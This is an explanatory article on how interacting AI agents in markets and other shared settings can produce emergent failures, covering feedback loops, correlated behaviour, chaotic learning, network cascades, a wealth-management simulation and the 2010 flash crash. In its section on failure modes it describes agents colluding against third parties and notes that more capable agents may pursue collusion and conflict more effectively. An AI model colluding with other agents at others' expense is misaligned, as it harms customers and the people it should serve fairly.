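# Interacting AI Agents in Markets, Politics and War: How Their Combined Behaviour Becomes Unpredictable

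## What an AI agent is and why interaction is a separate source of failure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions that change its surroundings. Agents already trade, set prices, answer customers' questions and write software, and they increasingly meet other agents doing the same. When several agents share a market, a website or a battlefield, each one's actions change the conditions the others respond to. The system as a whole can then fail, for instance through a sudden crash or an escalating dispute, even if every agent works as its designers intended. An emergent failure is a harmful outcome of the whole system that no part produces on its own.

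Computer scientists have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and finds that it persists at the leading AI companies. In defining agents, OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. The definition above is close to the one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which is based on goal-directed action "with limited external control".

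### From tool to agent

A traveller needs a flight that reaches Lisbon by noon on Friday and wants to spend less than $300. A static tool is software that returns an output when asked and leaves every action to a person. With such a tool, the traveller types in the dates, gets a list of fares, compares them, checks the calendar, enters a card number and files the confirmation. If the airline reschedules the flight a week after the booking, the traveller has to notice and start again.

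An agent receives the goal and the budget and works out the steps itself. It looks up fares, finds that the cheapest flight lands at one o'clock, rejects it, tries a second airport, pays with a stored card and saves the confirmation. When the airline moves the departure, the agent rebooks.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents by a loop in which the agent plans, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) does the planning. Surrounding software, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. Other agents affect the loop through what the agent observes. If somebody else's agent buys the last cheap seat and the fare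 goes up, the agent observes the new fare as it would any other outcome.

The loop separates agents from other systems, but agents vary widely. A system is more agentic the more it works towards a goal instead of executing one instruction, plans ahead, has access to tools and money, remembers, adapts, and acts without a person's approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy on six levels adapted from the scale for self-driving cars, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They separately grade an agent's power over its surroundings, which they illustrate with two financial programs, one that recommends trades and one that executes trades worth millions. Both could run on the same model, so how agentic a model is depends on what it is connected to.

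OpenAI's Dots show how far ordinary consumers have moved along the scale. In November 2025, *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) could still use ChatGPT on its own as the example of a system that is not agentic. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, a rival to Meta's Muse, inside ChatGPT. Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through any accounts the user gives them access to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended access from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20.

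OpenAI has kept people involved in financial transactions. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), the company's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent spots a $300 price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. How much that approval restrains the agent depends on how carefully the user reviews its requests. Someone who accepts every request without reading it has, in effect, moved the agent further up the scale.

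### Four systems compared

The evidence on interacting agents comes from systems of very different kinds. The table sets four typical ones side by side.

| | Fixed-rule trading algorithm | Pricing program that learns | Language-model agent | Automated missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Implicit in its rules | One number, usually profit | Stated in words, sometimes open-ended | Stop incoming missiles |
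| Planning | None | Little | Many steps, revised on the way | A fixed sequence of track and fire |
| Reach | Orders on an exchange | A firm's prices | Whatever accounts and software it has access to | Lethal force |
| Memory | The state of the current order | Past prices and sales | Notes and records, sometimes across tasks | Current radar tracks |
| Adaptation | None until a programmer changes the rules | Yes, in prices only | Yes, in its whole approach to a task | None during operation |
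| Human approval | None for single orders | None for single prices | Varies, common for payments | A short time to override |

A fixed-rule trading algorithm follows what Lassiter and Bent call condition-action rules: if the price falls by a set amount, sell a set number of shares. It operates in a loop, since its sales move the price and the price triggers its next sale. But it does badly on a test of autonomy that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. By this test, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A learning pricing program, such as those that German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017, passes in part. It adjusts to rivals' prices and the weather, but it can only change prices.

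No single scale from less to more agentic fits the weapon, because it does almost no planning or learning, yet its actions are irreversible and humans have little time to intervene. In 2003 the operators of an American missile-defence system had one minute to override it before it shot down a British plane.

The programs in the classic flash crashes (very fast, deep price falls followed by quick recoveries, the best known being that of 6 May 2010) sit near the bottom of the scale. They could not read the news or judge whether a price made sense, and they were far less agentic than the agents of 2026. As late as February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described most trading and pricing algorithms as relatively unsophisticated compared with the best AI systems of the day. Any claim that what happened to those programs will also happen to language-model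 agents therefore needs an argument to support it.

Any agents that respond to each other's outputs can form a feedback loop, in which each action changes the conditions that prompt the next, even if the agents have no intelligence. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million.

It is harder to predict what the agents will do in such a situation. A language-model agent might recognise that the price is absurd and stop. But if thousands of agents run on the same few models, they may all misjudge an unusual situation in the same way at the same moment, which is a form of correlated behaviour. We can't learn which effect is stronger from the older programs, so we need evidence from newer agents.

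### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

The year before their report on controls, the Gradient Institute researchers wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). There are good reasons for this claim.

Passing a test is evidence that an agent behaves acceptably in situations like those tested. In a group, however, the situations an agent faces come largely from other agents, which are also reacting to it, and the testers may never have tried anything similar.

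Harm can also result from a combination of actions that are safe separately. A driver who keeps left and a driver who keeps right could each pass a driving test alone, but they can collide when they share a road. Let H(a₁, …, aₙ) be the harm that results when n agents take the actions a₁ to aₙ. Testing agents one at a time measures H while one action varies and the rest are fixed or absent. If H were just a sum of separate contributions, h₁(a₁) + … + hₙ(aₙ), good results for every agent would limit the total harm. Harm in a market does not add up this way. One fund can sell a modest block of shares without disturbing the price, but forty funds that follow the same rule in the same minute will disturb it.

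Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents that serve their users faithfully will clash if their users' interests do. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the risks of a single agent with its tools from the risks that arise when agents imitate, persuade and coordinate with one another.

According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), such group dynamics "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". Testing agents individually is still necessary. Reid and colleagues note in their 2026 report that many group failures spread or magnify a fault in a single agent, and individual testing can find that fault early.

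Groups of agents are hard to test. If each of ten agents can be in any of ten internal states, the group has ten billion possible combinations. Language-model agents also behave partly at random, so testers have to repeat each trial many times. Developers resort to simplified simulations, which can differ widely from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing agents, but describes practice in this area as still being researched.

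Researchers also have less interaction to observe than the publicity around agents suggests. In mid-2026 the Gradient Institute team consulted a selection of companies and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Agents interacted mostly by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. Walmart used agents to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers still used human negotiators. The team did see consumers' agents beginning to use companies' online services as customers. The consultations were not a representative survey, and the team called the result a snapshot of a fast-moving field.

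### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues drew up the most widely used classification of the subject for the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025. They derive three failure modes by asking whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share the same objective.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same aim fail to reach it because their actions are incompatible. For example, two friends agree to meet at the station but wait at different entrances.

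Conflict here means any case in which agents with different aims reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose that AI assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later. Each user gains a little freedom of choice, but the restaurants appear full, and most people would have been better off if each user had booked only one table. The term does not apply when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because no such improvement is possible.

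Collusion is when agents that ought to compete cooperate instead, at the expense of others. For example, if two petrol stations on the same road stop undercutting each other, motorists pay more for petrol.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion, to diminish as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. In their view, conflict and collusion stem from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents may pursue them more effectively.

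Seven risk factors make these failures more likely:

- Information asymmetries arise when one party knows something relevant that another does not, as with the seller of a used car who knows about the gearbox.
- Network effects are large changes in a group's behaviour that come from small changes in its members or connections, as when one misheard whisper early in a game of telephone alters the message for everyone after it.
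- Selection pressures favour some kinds of behaviour over others, as in a sales office that promotes only the top earner and ends up with staff who will not help each other.
- Destabilising dynamics are runaway effects among agents that adapt to one another, like guests at a party who raise their voices to be heard over the other guests until everybody is shouting.
- Problems of commitment and trust block deals that would benefit both sides, as when two strangers online each refuse to send the money or the goods first.
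- Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that its members lack: no single termite can build a mound, and a colony can.
- Multi-agent security covers weaknesses that exist only because there are many participants, as in an apartment block where one careless tenant props open the front door.

The team says these categories overlap and are incomplete, and the support for them is uneven. Of the report's thirteen case studies, three are historical events, seven come from earlier research and three are the team's own experiments. The researchers knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, a summary published with the report, that most of the dynamics had not yet appeared.

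Oddly, Hammond and colleagues list the 2010 flash crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under none of their three failure modes. The failure modes sort cases by the agents' goals, which can explain very little about a crash. In such cases, the risk factors provide most of the explanation.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People call the behaviour of interacting agents unpredictable in three different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

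Some failures go unpredicted because nobody looked for them in advance. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety, fewer than on any other theme. The count understates the total because it leaves out work that stays within one field. A failure that a week of joint testing would have revealed was predictable, and the remedy is to do that testing.

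In other systems, tiny differences at the start produce large differences in the outcome. If each round of interaction doubles any discrepancy, an initial error e grows to e × 2ⁿ after n rounds. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity being forecast after thirty rounds. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten rounds. Mathematicians call this sensitivity chaos. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents rises, though they knew of no instance in the leading AI systems of early 2025. The randomness of language-model agents has a similar practical effect, because two runs from an identical start can diverge. A tester who cannot predict which runs will end in a crash may still be able to estimate how many will by running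 repeated trials.

Finally, the information that a forecast needs may exist but be private to the participants. In a card game, the cards have already been dealt, but each player sees only one hand. Traders likewise know the price at which their own programs will sell and have good reason to hide it. Reid and colleagues describe how organisations cannot inspect each other's agents and keep separate logs. More computing power does not help a forecaster who lacks such private information, but disclosure does. A regulator entitled to see everyone's orders might foresee a cascade, a failure that spreads from one participant to the next, when none of the participants could.

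## Theoretical models of how sound agents produce unstable systems

Economists, physicists and sociologists have described several ways a system can fail while every part of it works properly. Most of their models are simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. Each model rests on assumptions that a real market or network may not meet, and different models imply different remedies.

### Positive feedback

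The $24 million textbook shows the simplest mechanism. In spring 2011, a researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. The researcher found fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's blog post, quoted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011).

Eisen watched the new copies from 8 to 18 April and concluded that two programs were setting their prices. He calculated that one charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other 1.27059 times, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names the first seller as profnath and the second as bordeebook. Undercutting a rival slightly is ordinary business, and Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because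 it owned no copy and would have to buy its rival's to fill an order, according to the newsletter AskWoody.

Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price doesn't change. Together, they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268, in every round. From an illustrative starting point of $50, the price passes $23 million after 55 rounds. The rise from $1.73 million to the peak takes about eleven rounds.

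The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon rose to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. Someone had corrected profnath's price, but bordeebook's rule was evidently still running.

The key quantity here is the loop gain, the further change that one unit of change causes after one pass round a feedback loop. An extra dollar on profnath's price in one round led to an extra $1.27 in the next, so the loop gain was about 1.27.

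When the gain is below 1, the loop magnifies a shock but then dies out. Suppose a share price falls by 1% and the fall triggers sales that push it down by another g%, where g is the gain. That second fall triggers more sales, which push the price down by a further g²%, and so on. The total fall, in percent, is 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original shock, a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five and a gain of 0.95 by twenty. If traders become slightly quicker to sell and the gain rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the same bad news makes the price fall four times as far.

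At a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The change grows until something outside the loop stops it, such as an owner who notices, a trader who runs out of money, or a circuit breaker (a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far).

The formula assumes that the gain stays constant. In markets, the gain depends on liquidity, the ability to trade immediately without moving the price much, and liquidity tends to fall when prices are falling. A gain measured on a quiet day may therefore be lower than the gain during a sell-off.

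### Correlated behaviour

Agents can also destabilise a system without reacting to each other at all, if they tend to do the same thing at the same time. Let s² be the variance of one agent's trades, a measure of how widely they swing, and let r be the correlation between any two agents, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The variance of the average trade of n agents is then

s² [ r + (1 − r)/n ].

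The second term shrinks as agents join, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the first term does not depend on n. With 1,000 agents and r = 0, the variance of the average is s²/1,000. With r = 0.2 it is about s²/5, which is about 200 times as large, so the average swings about 14 times as widely (the square root of 200). That is about the variance you would get from five independent agents, and adding another million agents would barely reduce it.

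A correlation of 0.2 may be low for language models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Trading on the gap pushes prices towards their true value, so they subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared the remainders. Roughly half of the variance in a single model's remainder was shared across the models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. At that level, the combined trades of a thousand agents swing about 22 times as widely as they would if the agents were independent.

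More capable models resembled each other more. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. But the comparison covered only seven models, or 21 pairs, and the researchers averaged five answers per model before comparing them. Averaging removes some of the randomness that distinguishes individual agents, so the correlations between single agents are probably lower than these figures.

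In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work for the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity, prove a similar result for harm in general: however many agents share one model, the risk that comes from the model itself never averages out. They add that agents may defer to each other more under stress, so the correlation between them can rise even when no outside event has hit them all. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting them to real markets as an unsolved problem.

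### Learning against other learners

An agent's best strategy can keep changing when its opponents are also learning. Game theorists usually predict which strategies players will settle on by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each move a one-third chance.

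*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) tested whether two simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors would reach equilibrium. Each player mixed its moves, and played a move more often if it did better than that player's average. If Anna plays too much rock, Ben starts to play more paper. Anna then plays more scissors, which leads Ben to play more rock.

Under the usual scoring, the players' mixes of moves cycled forever in a regular pattern. When the scoring was changed so that one player gained a little from every tie at the other's expense, the motion became chaotic from some starting points, even though the model contained no randomness. In one run, the gap between two nearly identical starts doubled about every fourteen units of the model's time. Starting points that led to chaotic motion lay so close to those that led to regular motion that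 nobody could tell in advance which kind a given start would produce.

Averaged over time, the two players earned what they would have earned at the equilibrium, though their earnings swung more along the way.

Only some games have this effect. Learners tend to cycle when each player's best reply gives the other a reason to switch moves, so that the only equilibrium is for both to choose their moves at random, with set probabilities. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds cycles or mild chaos in such games even when each player has only two moves.

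In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied larger games, with randomly drawn payoffs and two players who each had fifty possible moves. The outcome depended largely on how far the players' interests clashed and how long they remembered. When one player's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, their strategies settled. When their payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, their strategies kept changing, often chaotically. Forgetting stabilises play because it pulls players back towards trying every move equally. This also explains why Sato and colleagues, whose players forgot nothing, found chaos in a game of pure opposition.

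In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculated that the range of conditions in which learning reliably settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Hammond and colleagues base their statement that chaos becomes the norm on this work. The calculation was mainly approximate, because a game with ten players and ten moves each already needs a hundred billion random payoffs. Random payoffs also differ from those of a real market, whose rules people designed with some care.

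One might hope that agents with the same interests would be safe. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, show otherwise. Their model fits drivers who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. If x is the share of drivers on the first road today and all drivers learn alike, tomorrow's share is

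x / [ x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)) ],

where b is the share at which both roads are equally slow and a measures how sharply drivers react. Let b be 30%, and suppose that 40% of drivers start on the first road. With a = 5, the share goes to 29% the next day and 30% the day after, and stays there. With a = 20, it goes to 8%, then 87%, then almost zero, then 3%, then 87% again. Every driver sensibly avoids yesterday's traffic jam, and together they create today's.

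Bielawski and colleagues proved that slow learners always settle, while fast enough learners become chaotic unless the two roads are equally good, even when the population mixes many kinds of driver. The long-run average is still correct. In the example with a = 20, the share averages about 30%, but miscoordination makes the drivers' total delay nearly 80% higher than it needs to be, which anybody who looked only at averages would miss.

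The number a also rises in proportion to the number of drivers, because each road's delay depends on total traffic. With four times as many drivers, each learning as before, a would rise from 5 to 20. A learning rule that passes every test in a small group can therefore fail in a large one. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) proves that letting agents adjust their own learning speed does not reliably solve the problem.

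These learners all follow fixed formulas. Language-model agents adapt less rigidly, for instance by writing notes to themselves, and it is unclear how closely the formulas describe their behaviour.

### Cascades through networks

In the models so far, every agent responds to all the others at once. In many systems, though, an agent responds only to the few others it deals with, so trouble has to spread from one agent to the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed the standard model of this, as *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* recounts. Each agent switches (sells, fails or adopts a rumour) once the fraction of its neighbours that have switched reaches its own threshold.

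Duncan Watts later applied the threshold rule to random networks. An agent with k neighbours switches after a single neighbour does if its threshold is 1/k or less. *Local cascades induced global contagion* uses Watts's term "vulnerable" for such agents, and calls agents "stable" if they need more than one neighbour to switch first.

Suppose every agent has four neighbours and fails once 25% of them have failed. One failure then makes all four neighbours fail, each of those makes its other three neighbours fail, and so on. In a large network with few loops, more than 100,000 agents have failed after ten steps. If the threshold is 26% instead, one failed neighbour out of four is not enough to make an agent fail, so the first failure does not spread.

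*Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* sets out Watts's general condition: a large cascade becomes possible when each vulnerable agent that switches causes, on average, more than one other to switch. This resembles the rule for loop gain. The paper also notes that if enough agents fail at the start, a large cascade follows whatever the threshold.

Extra connections give a failure more routes to spread, but they also make each agent less likely to fail when one neighbour does, because that neighbour is a smaller fraction of the total. Large cascades therefore need a network that is neither too sparse nor too dense, as *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains. Adding links can make a sparse network more prone to large cascades and a fairly dense one less prone.

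Small differences between agents can also decide the outcome. In an example like one Granovetter used, a hundred traders can all see each other. One sells unprompted, one sells after seeing one sale, one after seeing two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first sale sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and so on until everybody sells. If the trader who needs to see one sale is replaced with another who needs to see two, the first trader sells and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and a survey of average nervousness would not reveal the difference.

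Researchers have applied threshold models to rumours, bank failures and breakdowns in technical networks, according to *Control of cascading failures using protective measures*. In the basic version, an agent that has switched state can never switch back, and the reasons its neighbours switched have no effect on it. But a bank has less reason to panic if it can see that its neighbour failed because of fraud. Language-model agents could in principle take such reasons into account, which a fixed-rule program cannot do.

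### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow reached similar conclusions without equations. After studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because there is time to deal with a problem in one department before it affects others. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow called their accidents normal because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

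A system with more components can be more prone to accidents even if the components are equally good, because many more pairs of them can interact. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of interacting disastrously, the smaller system has about a 0.45% chance of an accident in a year and the larger one about a 39% chance. Safety devices are components too, so adding them can create new ways to fail.

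Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, objected that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. The crews trained constantly, kept backups and reported their own mistakes. In an emergency, they let the person who knew most take charge, regardless of rank. The group called these high-reliability organisations.

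The political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had an excellent safety record, but Sagan found a series of near misses and sided largely with Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because neither complexity nor coupling has an agreed measure, and a long run without accidents is compatible with Perrow's theory.

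For AI agents, much depends on who runs the system. A carrier has one captain, one set of rules and a crew that trains together. Agents in a market belong to rival firms that cannot inspect each other's software, so nobody can build the habits that the Berkeley group admired. An electricity grid falls in between, because its operator controls the wires but not the companies that trade power on them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents on such a grid might herd, collude without an agreement or make prices chaotic. These scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is.

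### A model of automated wealth management

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026), the independent researcher Kohli combines several of these mechanisms in one simulation, with numbers set from data where possible. The simulation models a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Every day each agent forms a view of twenty large American companies, decides what to hold, checks the client's risk and trades. The agents follow simple rules and are not language models. Price movements combine 33 years of real share returns with the effect of the agents' trades.

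Two automatic risk rules matter most, and either is prudent for a single client. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile. Three in ten sell half of a client's shares once the client has lost more than 15% from the peak.

Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents' opinions amount to. The answer is

1 / { (1 − h) [ c + (1 − c)H ] },

where h is the part of an agent's view that is personal to the client, c is how far different companies' models agree, and H measures how concentrated the market for models is. For H, Kohli takes 0.66, from a month in which one chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use, and for c the 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. With h at 0.4, millions of clients amount to about two independent investors. Even if no provider had more than a tiny share, they would amount to only 3.5.

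The figure of two independent investors is less reliable than it seems, because Kohli uses the share of chatbot use as a proxy for the share of investment advice and gives no source for the value of h. Raising h to 0.8 increases the figure from two to six.

Kohli again derives the 1/(1 − g) multiplier, this time for selling that feeds on itself. The gain, g, rises with the agents' share of the market and the strength of their risk rules. The standard simulation assumes, with support from trading data, that a sale four times as large moves the price only twice as far, so a selling spiral weakens as it grows. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which prices move in proportion to sales and every agent follows a risk rule. Even then, with agents managing up to 20% of the market, the gain reached only 0.06, which enlarges a shock by about 6%.

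Most of the damage comes from many agents selling at once. Kohli measures it by the five-day fall that agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. That fall is 0.6% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% when they manage 5% and 2.2% when they manage 15%. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. The replay probably overstates the effect somewhat, since automated selling had already contributed to the real prices of 2020. In the slower decline of 2008, agents made the final low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy back.

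Kohli then tried out remedies on identical simulated markets in which agents managed 5% of the money:

| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling | Change in clients' welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Strong random noise in agents' views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
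| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spread trades, different settings and a cap together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Having more providers has no effect here because opinions about companies mostly move money from one share to another. The whole market falls only when agents cut their total holdings, which the risk rules determine. The combined remedy reduced worst-case selling by 59% to 70% across fourteen changes to the assumptions. Its apparent benefit to clients did not hold up, and Kohli concludes only that it does them no measurable harm.

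These results mostly concern a different danger from the one Nagaraj and Lee want to reduce by limiting dependence on any single model, so the two works conflict less than they seem to. Kohli also simulated false information reaching the customers of one provider. It pushed the market down by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it was one of ten providers of equal size. A regulator worried about both dangers would therefore need more providers, to protect against a faulty or hacked model, and varied risk rules, to protect against agents all trading the same way at once.

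Kohli also proposes a warning signal that uses the agents' combined trades, market volatility and an estimate of how far trades move prices. In the test markets held back from a set of 240 simulated markets, the signal explained 56% of the variation in later worst-case selling, while the concentration of providers explained none. Platforms could use encryption to add up their clients' trades, so a supervisor would see the total but no individual account. This would give the supervisor some of the private information that no single participant has.

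### Reasons to expect stability

Everyday experience suggests that most markets and networks work most of the time, and the main theoretical reason is negative feedback. When a price falls, some traders see a bargain and buy, which contributes a negative gain to the loop. If automatic sellers contribute a gain of 0.8 and bargain hunters contribute −0.5, the total is 0.3, and a shock grows by a factor of about 1.4 instead of the 5 it would reach without the bargain hunters.

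Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must be buying high and selling low, so they lose money and eventually leave. The speculators who are left steady the market. Arbitrage, buying something where it is too cheap and selling it where it is too expensive, also steadies prices. Kohli's model has no traders who deliberately bet against the agents, though Kohli acknowledges that such traders could soften the falls, or worsen them by selling first.

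Ross and colleagues found support for the optimistic view in a simulated market with one share. When language-model traders could see the share's true value, the price followed it more closely as more of them took part. But when every trader also read the same commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with traders who acted at random. Arbitrage requires a trader who knows better than the crowd, and a group of agents with the same model and news feed may not include one.

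Negative feedback can also be too strong. The drivers who all abandon the busy road overcorrect the original error and create a larger one. In general, a gain between 0 and −1 calms a system, while a gain below −1 produces growing swings.

Diversity among agents usually makes a system more stable, but the effect depends on which trait varies. In Kohli's model, varying the agents' risk settings halved the worst-case selling. Varying their opinions increased it slightly, because trades based on shared opinions had been absorbing some of the forced sales. In Granovetter's crowd, selling can spread because the traders' thresholds form an unbroken range. If all hundred traders needed to see fifty sales before selling, none would sell.

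A model can prove that certain assumptions lead to a crash or to calm, but not that a real market satisfies them, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice. In Kohli's work, for example, a simplified calculation suggested that slower trading would be the best remedy for the rule that responds to volatility but would not help with the rule that responds to losses. The full simulation showed the reverse. Slower trading reduced worst-case selling by 34% when all agents followed the loss rule, but by only 19% when they all followed the volatility rule, where varying the agents' settings worked far better. In another test, Kohli made liquidity dry up more severely in bad times, and one of three simulated markets without remedies collapsed. Trading records are needed to establish how severely liquidity dries up in real markets.

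## Reconstructions of flash crashes

On the morning of 6 May 2010, traders had standing offers to buy nearly $6 billion worth of the most heavily traded US stock-index future. By 2:45 p.m. those offers had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's total, and prices were collapsing. Most of the fall reversed within about twenty minutes. Investigators have since reconstructed this flash crash second by second from trading records, but they still disagree about what caused it.

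An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 100 at $9.98. Someone who sells 250 contracts at once, at any price, uses up the first two levels and half of the third, so the price drops by two cents. If ten times as many buyers were waiting, the same sale would not move the price. Market makers help fill the book by offering to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. They earn the difference, but avoid holding much for long because a fall in the price could wipe out their earnings. A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. One such future, the E-mini, trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or about $55,000 per contract that day. A fund that owns shares can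 protect itself by selling E-minis, because the seller gains when the index falls.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares, investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Their staffs released final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The times and volumes in this account come mainly from the summary of those findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

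Worries about Greek government debt unsettled markets from the opening. At about 1:00 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply, and the New York Stock Exchange began automatically pausing trading in individual shares much more often than usual. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-minis had by then dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

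At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year the company had made a sale at least as large, using both manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for this entire order.

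The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold what they buy only briefly. Together they accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and simultaneously sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. Their trades kept futures and share prices in line, and so passed the selling pressure from Chicago to the share markets.

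From 2:41 through 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. They competed for buyers with the mutual fund's program, which was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and SPY fell with it.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. With so few other buyers left, the price dropped another 1.7%, to a low of 1,056 index points.

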